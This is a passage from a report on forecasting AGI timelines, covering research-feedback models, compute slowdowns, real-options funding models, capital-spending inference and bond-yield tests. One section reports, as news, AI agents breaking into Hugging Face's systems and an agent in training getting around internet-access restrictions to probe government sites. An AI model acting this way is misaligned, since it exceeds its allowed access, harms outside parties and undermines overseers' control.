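### When AI does part of the research

So far, firms have had to pay for research effort. Once AI systems can do research, better algorithms also increase the effort available, so progress can speed up even if the budget stays the same.

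In the limiting case, AI does all the research and effort is proportional to A. The production function then becomes dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant. If λ is greater than β, every doubling of A takes less time than the one before. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months, compared with more than 40 if every doubling took 4.5 months. Under this formula, A reaches infinity after a finite time, which Chan and his co-authors treat as the point where the model breaks down. If λ is less than β, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows unless spending rises.

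A forecast that fits progress to past budgets would miss such an acceleration, because the data come from a period when people did the research. Past spending would be a poor guide to what additional spending could achieve.

#### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI has reached that point. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Progress sustains itself without extra inputs if the product of these three numbers is more than 1:

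- the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index, which nobody has measured properly
- the number of index points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is about 6.5

The unknown number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. As a rough comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overstate how much AI helps them and engineers' work is only part of research.

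This is reasonable evidence that progress was not self-sustaining over that period, but the margin depends on the return to research. *Estimating Idea Production* found that dividing one growth rate by the other, as Cunningham and colleagues do, probably overstated the return in chess substantially. Li and colleagues quote an interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for the return. The threshold rises to 21% at the low end of that interval and falls to 7% at the high end, which the 9% estimate would already exceed.

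The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the figure may have been much higher at the end of that period than at the start. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, citing OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In METR's August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. If the growth rate tripled now, effective compute would reach the median in the worked example in 20 months instead of five years.

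The speed of AI progress alone is a poor test of whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI into AI research with the growing difficulty of that research, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other on average. Feedback can pass the critical point before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as a spending boom.

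#### What could hold the feedback back

AI may speed up only some of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half of the computing, and AI improves just one of them. Even if that process ends up needing no computing at all, total efficiency only doubles, and then progress stalls until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

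AI could also get much better at improving algorithms than at most other things, because algorithms are easy to test automatically and a lot of ordinary work has no quick test of success. AGI as defined here must be able to do virtually every cognitive task, so faster progress in coding and mathematics alone might bring it only slightly closer. That progress might also lead to more general methods, such as ways of learning from far fewer examples.

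Li and colleagues study how chance affects the timing. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and they arrive more often as AI gets better. They use the values of λ and β from the working paper and a starting pace equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, and calculate when the formula reaches infinity:

| Size of each improvement | Average time | 90% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
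| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost zero |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

A few large breakthroughs make the date much less predictable than many small ones do. Even with this randomness, whether the acceleration happens depends on whether λ/β is above 1. Li and colleagues say these dates are not forecasts, and the time is counted only from the point when AI already does all the research.

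Uncertainty about the ratio matters more in the long run. With a distribution chosen to match the 0.73-to-2.09 interval, there is a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the median time is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it will take more than five years, because acceleration is very slow when the ratio is barely above 1.

Training and releasing a new system takes time, so today's research relies on systems built from older ideas. In Li and colleagues' model, any fixed delay of this kind also prevents infinite progress, though growth is still extremely fast.

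### Slower growth in computing

Whitfill and colleagues study the opposite case, in which AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of computing. They assume that the computing available for experiments is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. If growth in computing halves, growth in algorithmic efficiency eventually halves too, and so does growth in the time horizon. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen months.

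Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose models were trained with similar methods but different amounts of computing. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute. A single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its computing. This supports the link from computing to capability but doesn't test the assumption about experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues describe their evidence as limited.

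They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Both dates for the 50% milestone may be too late if horizons keep doubling as quickly as they have recently, but the calculation still shows that a modest change in the growth of computing power can delay milestones by years.

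The same reasoning lowers the probability of AGI under the spending freeze in the worked example. The 21% estimate assumed that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate. Suppose instead that the yearly order of magnitude consists of 0.4 from spending, 0.15 from cheaper computing and 0.45 from algorithms. With spending frozen, computing grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, or 27% of its previous rate. If algorithmic progress immediately slows in the same proportion, the five-year probability of AGI is 7%. If it slows gradually, as the production function implies, the probability is about 10% when β is 1.

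Whitfill and colleagues say that their model fails if AI can accelerate research without more computing. So their disagreement with those who expect rapid feedback is largely about whether clever researchers can do without experiments. Whitfill and Wu earlier tried to settle this using changes in wages and computing prices, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams at AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

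### When money does not become progress

All these models assume that firms turn their budgets into computing power and then use it. Local opposition already stops some data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*, which counted at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local pushback in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years. The three-year total is only about a ninth of the five large firms' capex for 2026, so the direct effect is modest. Shortages of electricity or chips could have a larger effect, since they would hit every developer at once.

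In 2026, OpenAI had the money and the chips but stopped some of its training for safety reasons. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

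A longer interruption followed in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

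A training pause postpones arrival directly, but a short one has little effect. If all developers lost two weeks of growth, the five-year probability in the worked example would fall by about half a percentage point. If they lost a whole year, it would fall from 47% to 34%. Shelving a finished model doesn't postpone arrival directly, because the model already exists, but it reduces the revenue that pays for the next one.

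Even these figures may overstate the loss. Firms keep installing chips during a pause, so they can train larger systems when they resume, and a pause at one company doesn't stop its rivals. A forecaster can't predict pauses from budgets, and so has to estimate their frequency and length separately.

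## How long a firm would keep paying for an uncertain invention

Models that project spending forward assume that somebody will keep paying. Gries and Naudé used a real options model to try to determine whether a firm would do so without having achieved AGI. Naudé and colleagues developed the same approach in their 2024 book chapter.

A real option is the value of being able to postpone an irreversible decision until more is known. Suppose a product costs $80 million to launch and is worth $100 million today, so launching now earns $20 million. In a year it will be worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal probability. A firm that waits will launch only in the first case and earn $70 million, so waiting is worth $35 million on average, or $33 million after discounting for a year at 5%. The firm should wait, even though launching now is profitable. If the two possible values were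 $190 million and $10 million, waiting would be worth $52 million after discounting, so greater uncertainty gives the firm more reason to wait.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when firms should adopt AI, cautions that a decision made in stages is not always a real option. To have one, the firm needs a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a meaningful choice to make then. AGI research fits these conditions rather loosely, because a firm that delays its launch has to keep paying for research and a rival may launch first.

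### Cost, potential profit and the launch threshold

In Gries and Naudé's model, a firm spends a constant amount C on research each year. If it launches AGI at time T, its accumulated cost is

I(T) = ∫₀ᵀ C e^(r(T−t)) dt = C(e^(rT) − 1)/r

where r is the interest rate. A firm that spends $10 billion a year at 5% interest has an accumulated cost of $130 billion after ten years and $344 billion after twenty, of which $144 billion is interest.

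Potential profit, Y, is what the firm would earn each year if it launched the system it has today. Y follows a compound Poisson process, which means it stays constant between jumps that come at random times and vary randomly in size. Breakthroughs raise it, and backlashes such as a failed line of research, a new regulation or a rival's product lower it. Most real options models instead assume that value changes continuously, which Gries and Naudé consider a poor description of a field with a history of sudden booms and winters.

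Profit goes on jumping after the launch. If those later jumps make it grow at an average rate g, the launch is worth roughly Y/(r − g), and the firm's net gain is that amount minus I(T). The firm launches when its potential profit reaches the threshold

Y* = β/(β − 1) × (r − g) × I(T)

(Gries and Naudé write out g as a pair of integrals.) The last two terms give the profit at which the firm breaks even. The first term is the premium for waiting, where β depends on the interest rate and on the jumps expected before launch. With an accumulated cost of $130 billion, an interest rate of 5% and growth of 2%, the firm would break even on a profit of $3.9 billion a year. If the premium is 4, the firm waits until it expects four times that, or $15.6 billion a year.

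### The expected wait

The time this takes depends mainly on the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of potential profit:

u = λ(p/η₁ − q/η₂)

Here λ is the number of jumps per year (no longer the hazard per unit of spending), p is the chance that a jump is a breakthrough and q the chance that it is a backlash. Breakthroughs have a mean size of 1/η₁ and backlashes 1/η₂, in log units. Kou and Wang derived the formula in *First Passage Times of a Jump Diffusion Process* (2002) to price financial options. They proved that the expected time to reach a threshold is finite only if the drift is positive.

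As an invented example, suppose a jump comes every two years on average, so λ is 0.5. The mean breakthrough is 0.5 log units, which raises profit by 65%, and the mean backlash is 0.4, which cuts it by 33%. The threshold is fixed at 1.1 log units above today's profit, or about three times today's profit. If 60% of jumps are breakthroughs, the drift is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.16) = 0.07 log units a year, and the expected wait to reach the threshold is 1.1/0.07, or about 16 years.

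| Chance that a jump is a breakthrough | Drift per year | Expected wait | Expected wait including overshoot | Median wait (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.070 | 16 years | 23 years | 12 years |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 44 years | 64 years | 19 years |
| 0.44 | −0.002 | infinite | infinite | 30 years |

Profit moves in jumps, so it lands above the threshold instead of exactly on it. The fourth column corrects for this overshoot, which averages 0.5 log units here. With the correction, profit has to rise 1.6 log units on average, and the expected wait is about 45% longer.

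The expected wait for AGI can be infinite even when AGI will probably arrive. With p at 0.44, profit has a 97% chance of eventually reaching the threshold and about an even chance of doing so within thirty years. The average wait is infinite because profit never reaches the threshold in the other 3% of cases. Even with p at 0.5, a few very long waits pull the average up to more than three times the median. A forecast of AGI's arrival should therefore use the chance of reaching the threshold by a given date rather than the expected wait.

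### A threshold that keeps rising

The example keeps the threshold fixed, but in the model it rises every year with the accumulated cost. That cost always grows faster than the interest rate, because the firm adds new spending as well as interest. Potential profit must grow more slowly than the interest rate on average, or the firm would always gain by waiting and would never launch. (The jumps in the example are so large that average profit grows by at least 14% a year, so the threshold had to be fixed by assumption.) On average, profit therefore falls further behind the threshold each year, and a firm without an early run of breakthroughs may never launch.

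This odd result comes from counting money already spent. A firm that has spent $344 billion and could launch a system worth $300 billion recovers none of its spending by refusing to launch. It should compare the $300 billion with what it could expect from further research. Gries and Naudé's rule would suit a firm that had to repay its research costs only if it launched, but few AI companies are in that position.

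### More frequent and larger jumps

Gries and Naudé find that more frequent or larger jumps, whether before or after launch, can generally either hasten or delay the launch. More frequent jumps before the launch speed up the drift if it is positive, but they also make waiting more valuable, which raises the threshold.

A second invented example shows that the result can go in either direction. Breakthroughs and backlashes both average 0.25 log units, and 60% of jumps are breakthroughs. The accumulated cost stays fixed, and the threshold again starts 1.1 units away. The frequency of jumps then rises from one every four years to one and a half.

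| Interest rate | Premium for waiting | Expected wait, overshoot left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | rises from 4 to 17 | rises from 88 to 135 years |
| 10% | rises from 2.1 to 2.8 | falls from 88 to 73 years |

At a 5% interest rate, the firm is patient enough to hold out for a much better system, given the prospect of more breakthroughs. At 10%, it is less patient, and the faster drift matters more.

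The conditions that Gries and Naudé give for an earlier launch look wrong, though. They require that raising the profit threshold can shorten the expected wait, which is impossible because profit cannot reach a higher threshold before reaching or passing a lower one. Differentiating their formula for the wait gives a plus sign where they have a minus. The effect could still go either way, as the second example shows, but the published conditions are not a reliable guide to its direction.

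### Giving up

Gries and Naudé describe a firm that can launch, continue or stop at any moment. Their equations include a condition for starting the project and a threshold for launching, but no threshold for stopping, so a firm in the model keeps paying even after its potential profit has collapsed. The model therefore gives an expected time to launch, but not how long a firm would pay before giving up.

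As a crude stopping rule, suppose the firm in the first example gives up once its potential profit falls to a third of today's level.

| Chance that a jump is a breakthrough | Chance that the firm eventually launches | Average time until it launches or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 75% | 12 years |
| 0.50 | 59% | 13 years |
| 0.44 | 48% | 13 years |

The firm pays for about the same length of time in all three cases, although its chance of success differs widely. A long record of steady funding is therefore weak evidence that a project is going well. These results depend on the threshold below which the firm stops paying, and a firm with other income can afford a lower one.

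### Who can afford to try

Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI will be too expensive and time-consuming for most private entrepreneurs to develop. If anyone invents it, they expect the inventor to be a government, such as that of the United States or China, or a very large company, such as Google or Alibaba. Naudé and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in the chapter. Gries and Naudé also see a benefit in having few developers, who would find it easier to coordinate and avoid an arms race.

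This conclusion has held up fairly well since 2022, at least about the size of the payers. The five large technology firms have paid for most of the equipment, and published figures show no government spending on a comparable scale. OpenAI, a much younger company, is a partial exception. It could pay for its fast-growing use of computing because others provided much of the money and it had products to sell.

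The model assumes that profits begin only after the launch, but sales of existing products let a firm keep going for much longer. If those products bring in $8 billion a year and research costs $10 billion, the firm needs only $2 billion a year from investors.

The equations also give little support to the prediction that large firms would pay. They assume a firm that lives forever, doesn't mind risk and can borrow without limit, so it can afford any project. Gries and Naudé put no dollar amounts into the model. The prediction rests on earlier studies of radical innovation. *The Radical Innovation Investment Decision Refined* (Bilkic, Gries and Naudé, 2013) cites one such study, of 29 inventions that took 50 years on average to develop.

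### What rivals change

In this model, one firm decides alone, and rivals matter only through their effect on its potential profit. Real developers watch each other, and a firm that waits for a better system may lose the chance to launch first. In the second example, at 5% interest, the firm holds out for four times its break-even profit and waits 88 years on average. If fear of a rival made it willing to launch at break-even, the threshold would fall by 1.4 log units. The firm's potential profit starts only 1.1 log units below the original threshold, so it would launch at once.

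*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar point with a race between two developers. Launching costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both developers lose D. When the winner takes everything, each developer prefers launching to following once AGI is worth more than I/π. D doesn't affect this threshold because both developers bear the loss whichever of them launches.

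If I is $100 billion, π is 80% and D is $1 trillion, each developer will launch once AGI is worth $125 billion, although launching doesn't break even on average until AGI is worth $375 billion. Doubling D raises the break-even value to $625 billion but doesn't change the launch threshold. The calculation compares launching with letting the rival launch, so a developer who expects the rival to hold back faces a different choice. The paper leaves estimating the value of waiting to later research.

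*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) sets out conditions under which two rival firms can avoid rushing to invest before each other. Such a rush would destroy value for both.

Rivals can also prolong development. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose research carries a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops developing keeps earning from the technology it already has. A firm without a rival does best to stop once another year of development would raise profit by a smaller percentage than the yearly risk of disaster. If it would raise profit by 5% and the risk is 3%, the firm carries on.

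Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress does not reduce the percentage gain from a firm's own progress and may increase it, so the technology always advances at least as far with a rival as it would under a monopolist. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until a disaster occurs, since neither expects the other to respond in time. Rivalry may bring a launch forward but keep research going for longer, and a forecaster who used the single-firm model would miss both of these opposing effects.

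### Using the model in a forecast

Gries and Naudé's model gives a decision rule for an investor who wants to maximize profit, but not a calibrated date for AGI. Calibrating it would require at least the frequency of jumps, their sizes and the share that are breakthroughs. Gries and Naudé describe about four large jumps since the 1970s, two up and two down. Even if those were the right events to count, a 95% confidence interval for the share of breakthroughs would run from about 7% to 93%. In the first example, the expected wait becomes infinite when that share falls below 44%, so the historical record cannot show even whether the wait is finite.

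A more basic problem with forecasting from investment data is that research spending doesn't speed up progress in this model. The jumps arrive at the same rate whatever the firm spends, while a larger budget raises the accumulated cost and therefore the launch threshold. If the firm in the first example doubled its budget and its threshold doubled too, the expected wait at p = 0.6 would rise from 16 to 26 years. That result makes sense if C is what a particular firm has to pay to stay in research, which is lower for a more capable firm, but not as a forecast of what happens when the whole industry spends more. Such a forecast would require making λ or p depend on spending, which brings back the problem from the race models that the returns to research are unknown.

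The model's launch date reflects a commercial decision, so it can differ from the date AGI arrives. A firm could already have AGI as defined here, a system that does virtually any cognitive task, and hold it back because it expects a better one, fears regulation or wants to make it safer. The equations also allow a firm to launch a product that isn't AGI. Potential profit measures what a system would earn, so a narrow system could pass the threshold if it sold well enough.

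Nothing else in the mathematics is specific to AGI either. Bilkic and colleagues published the same model in 2013, with the same seven propositions, as a theory of radical innovation in general. Their examples include the microwave oven, penicillin and the digital camera, and they conclude that radical innovation is often too slow or expensive to attract private entrepreneurs. The 2022 paper applies the model to AGI without adding a term for computing power, algorithms or the difficulty of the problem.

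The model is still useful for correcting forecasts that extend a smooth spending trend for ten or twenty years. Firms keep reassessing their prospects, and one bad surprise can change their spending plans more than several years of ordinary news. A forecaster can allow for this by simulating breakthroughs and backlashes, adding a point at which firms give up, and counting how often funding lasts until the required research is done. In the model, uncertainty alone need not make a firm stop paying for research, because a firm that can postpone its launch benefits from large breakthroughs and can decline to launch after a backlash. It may therefore rationally keep funding a project whose most likely outcome is failure.

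## What capital spending and asset prices reveal about investors' beliefs

A firm can rationally fund a project that will probably fail, so a large AI budget doesn't prove that anyone at the firm expects AGI. Wachter and Wachter use revealed preference to infer what managers expect from the capital spending of five large technology firms. Other economists try to infer investors' beliefs from government bond prices.

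### From spending to a jump in productivity

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the productivity of the AI sector stays constant except for rare jumps, called booms. Each boom multiplies productivity by e^ξ, where ξ determines the size of the boom. Firms want capital in proportion to productivity, so if productivity doubles, they want twice as many chips and data centres. The amount of capital firms add therefore indicates how large a boom they think has occurred.

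Before the boom, the firms buy just enough equipment to replace what wears out. A quarter of their stock wears out each year, so their 2022 spending of $155 billion implies the initial stock, K, of $620 billion given earlier. After the boom they want e^ξ times as much. In the first year they replace worn-out equipment and build everything extra they want, and in the next three years they only maintain the larger stock. Their total investment I over the four years is

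I = K(0.25 + e^ξ − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × e^ξ)

which rearranges to

e^ξ = (I/K + 0.75)/1.75

Capital spending for 2024–2027 totals $2,452 billion, so the boom multiplied productivity by (2452/620 + 0.75)/1.75, or about 2.7. AI-sector output would rise from about $870 billion a year to $2.3 trillion once the new equipment was in place. Because the sector started at only about 3% of the economy, GDP would be about 5% larger.

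The calculation assumes that the last dollar invested breaks even. If firms expect it to make a profit, they must believe in a larger boom. The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Change to the calculation | Implied jump |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Leave out 2027 | 2.0 |
| Equipment loses a fifth of its value each year instead of a quarter | 2.5 |
| Firms reach the stock they want only at the end of 2027 | 3.5 |
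| Only half of the 2022 spending was for AI, and the other half has continued unchanged | 4.4 |

The 2027 figure matters because it makes up 44% of the total and is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate. The fourth row matches actual spending better than the original calculation does, since spending has risen every year instead of peaking in the first.

Managers believe this boom, whatever its size, happened before 2024, so the estimate contains no information about when the next one will come.

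### Where the probabilities come from

Wachter and Wachter have to assign probabilities to later booms. They give a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, which produces three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Addition to GDP from AI | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
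| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

They chose 50% because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability. They also cite existing AGI forecasts. In March 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in about 2028, with half of the probability between late 2026 and 2031. A forecaster who cited the model's scenarios as new evidence for AGI would therefore partly double-count those forecasts. The 50% is not derived from the spending data, since the boom size of 2.7 would be the same with any other probability.

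A 50% chance of a boom each year isn't a neutral choice either, because it implies a 75% chance of at least one boom in the two years. If the 50% instead applied to at least one boom in the two years, the yearly chance would be 29%, and the chance of two booms would fall from 25% to 9%. The results of Laplace's rule also depend on the length chosen for a trial.

After 2030, the yearly chance of a boom falls to 4%, a figure Wachter and Wachter derive from the stock market. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06% of share prices. Thirty-year government bonds paid 2.7% above inflation, and Wachter and Wachter assume investors want another 5% for the risk of owning shares, or roughly 8% in all. For shares to return that much with a 1% dividend, dividends must grow by about 7% a year. If every boom multiplies productivity by 2.7, a 4% yearly chance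 of a boom gives average growth of 0.04 × 1.7, or about 7% a year.

This estimate uses real prices, but it attributes all expected dividend growth across the whole market to AI booms. If dividends would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the estimated yearly chance of a boom falls to 3%. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares. Counting buybacks would lower the growth investors need and therefore the estimated chance.

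The paper's closest scenario to AGI comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times the AI sector's output after the first boom, and reaching it would take roughly three more booms. The table shows the chance of three more booms by 2040, holding the yearly chance of a boom at 4% after 2030.

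| Assumed chance of a boom in each of 2029 and 2030 | Chance of three further booms by 2040 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 23% |

All three rows fit the spending data equally well. They also describe AI's economic effects, and AGI could exist for some time before it added $52 trillion a year to output.

### Bubbles and races

Managers may be wrong about AI. Wachter and Wachter compare this possibility with the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, for which demand fell short. If customers don't want much more AI, the investments will lose money, share prices will fall and some firms may go bankrupt. That would show that managers were wrong, but it wouldn't undermine the estimate of what they believed. But if managers invest mainly because shareholders reward them for it, the spending doesn't reveal what they believe.

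Rivalry could also inflate the estimate, because firms in a race tend to spend more in total than the prize is worth. To address this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm, assuming it expects to be the only survivor.

| Firm | Capex in 2022, $ billion | Capex in 2024–2027, $ billion | Implied jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 |
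| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 |

The jump is at least twofold for every firm, so the overall result doesn't depend on any one of them. (Oracle's figure is so high largely because it started from very little.) But a firm that plans to take its rivals' customers needs more equipment, just as a firm with better technology does, and the formula counts both as higher productivity. If all five firms are building for the same customers, all five estimates are too high.

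Other biases can make capital spending understate expectations about AI. Cautious managers may invest less than their beliefs justify, and a firm with monopoly power may limit capacity to keep prices up. Wachter and Wachter say their results depend on the assumption that the firms as a group are not destroying value.

### Whether the spending needs AGI to pay off

In the model, every dollar of AI equipment has to earn 40 cents a year, with 25 cents to cover depreciation and 15 cents for investors. Based on the capital spending figures, the five firms will add about $1.5 trillion to their stock of equipment between the end of 2022 and the end of 2027. To break even, they would need to earn about $620 billion a year after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs took a third of revenue, they would need about $920 billion in annual sales. If the equipment instead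 lost a fifth of its value each year and investors accepted a 10% return, the required earnings would fall from $620 billion to about $480 billion.

AI that falls well short of AGI might earn these huge sums. The $620 billion equals the output of 3.5 million of the 300 million workers in Amodei's scenario, or about 1%. Wachter and Wachter also cite a May 2026 filing in which SpaceX estimated potential AI markets of $600 billion in digital advertising and $760 billion in consumer subscriptions. They regard the filing's total as a ceiling rather than a forecast, but neither market requires software that can do virtually any cognitive task.

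Firms may also build for a boom that hasn't happened yet, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that they expect only ordinary AI. They will build more if they think the boom is more likely or will be larger. Under Wachter and Wachter's equation for the best amount of capital, a firm would want 2.7 times its original equipment if it held any one of the beliefs in this table.

| When the boom happens | Size of the jump in productivity |
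|---|---|
| It already has | 2.7-fold |
| 50% chance in the coming year | 4.9-fold |
| 25% chance in the coming year | 10-fold |
| 10% chance in the coming year | 33-fold |
| 6.5% chance in the coming year | 60-fold |

A 60-fold jump from the AI sector's original output would be enough for Amodei's 300 million workers. The same spending is therefore consistent with either a moderate improvement that has already happened or a one-in-fifteen chance each year of something close to AGI. The firms' managers could even disagree about which of these they were paying for.

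The capital spending boom is therefore only modest evidence that AGI is near. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a boom would have a 90% chance if AGI were near. If AGI were not near, she gives it a 60% chance, with 40 points from profitable ordinary AI and 20 from mania or rivalry. The likelihood ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, which raises a prior of 20% to 27%. To get a ratio of 3, she would have to give the boom only a 30% chance if AGI were not near, which is hard to defend when ordinary AI already has paying customers.

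The implicit forecast that Sarma and colleagues see in this investment is mainly a forecast of profits. The spending would be better evidence about AGI if only AGI could make it pay off. An AI company that turned away paying customers to free its chips for research would provide stronger evidence than one that built another data centre to serve them.

### The interest-rate test

Government bonds offer a different test of investors' beliefs because their buyers are not betting on any company's sales. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first proposed this test in an online post, which they later turned into a paper. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. If investors expect AI to cause very fast growth or human extinction within a few decades, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation)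 should already be high.

In its simplest form, the argument rests on an equation known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. Rho (ρ) measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. Sigma (σ) measures how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. In an example from Chow and colleagues, ρ is 1% and σ is 1, so growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

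They define transformative AI as technology that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes extinction. AGI as this report defines it might do neither, so low interest rates could be consistent with AGI that affects the economy more slowly.

The 31% also applies only if investors are certain about future growth. An unsure investor averages a bond's value over the possible futures, so the effect on its yield is much smaller. Suppose a bond pays $1 in thirty years. If growth stays at 1%, the bond is worth 55 cents today. If growth jumps to 30% after twenty years, it is worth only 3 cents today, because its owner will be so much richer when it pays that another dollar will matter little. With a 20% chance of the jump, the bond is worth 45 cents, which is a yield of 2.7% instead of 2%. The table gives the yield for other probabilities.

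| Probability of the event after twenty years | 30-year real yield if the event is 30% growth | 30-year real yield if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 11.7% | no buyers |

The test can rule out that investors are almost certain of transformative AI, but it can barely distinguish a 10% chance from a 20% one. The yields implied by those two probabilities differ by less than half a percentage point, and many other things move yields by more than that.

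#### Evidence that growth raises rates

Economists once struggled to find a clear link between growth and real interest rates, partly because they had to guess how much inflation investors expected. Chow and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, along with professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. In the 2023 version of their paper, a one-percentage-point increase in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in the ten-year real rate on average. All of their estimates were in the expected direction, although changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in rates.

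With the half-point estimate, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% would raise rates by about 15 points instead of 29. A 15-point rise is still far outside normal experience, and the estimate is an extrapolation because no country in the data grew at anywhere near 30%.

The evidence on how the prospect of extinction would affect saving and investment comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment gave them longer to live. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect a shorter life, but they don't show how bond markets would react to a danger everyone shares.

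#### What current yields imply

When Chow and colleagues wrote their original post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood. Forecasters can't tell from the rates alone which is right. One who trusts markets should move her AGI date later, while one who thinks she knows more than bond traders can keep her date and conclude that bonds are overpriced.

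Investors may also be slow to correct such a mistake in prices. An investor who expected fast growth could profit by borrowing at today's long-term rates, but she might have to wait many years for other investors to agree with her. If she bet on extinction and was right, nobody would be left to pay her.

Yields have risen since then. Wachter and Wachter put the 30-year real yield at 2.7% in the spring of 2026. In the table above, a 20% chance of transformative AI produces the same yield, but only if the yield would otherwise be 2%. If it would have been 2.7% anyway, the implied chance is zero.

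Many estimates put the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that an economy would settle at in the long run, about one percentage point higher than in 2020. AI is probably not the main reason. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked at how markets moved when news about AI or government finances came out, and found that such news did not explain the increase. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

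#### Why AGI might not raise rates

Uncertainty can cancel much of the effect of growth. If growth is uncertain, the Ramsey rule gains another term:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

where Var is the variance of growth. People save more as a precaution when the future is less predictable, and this lowers the interest rate. In Wachter and Wachter's own calculation, with moderately cautious investors and an economy that AI already dominates, the real rate rises by only half a percentage point, from 3.6% to 4.2%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by three points. Bonds that barely react are therefore compatible with a belief in large but unpredictable AI booms.

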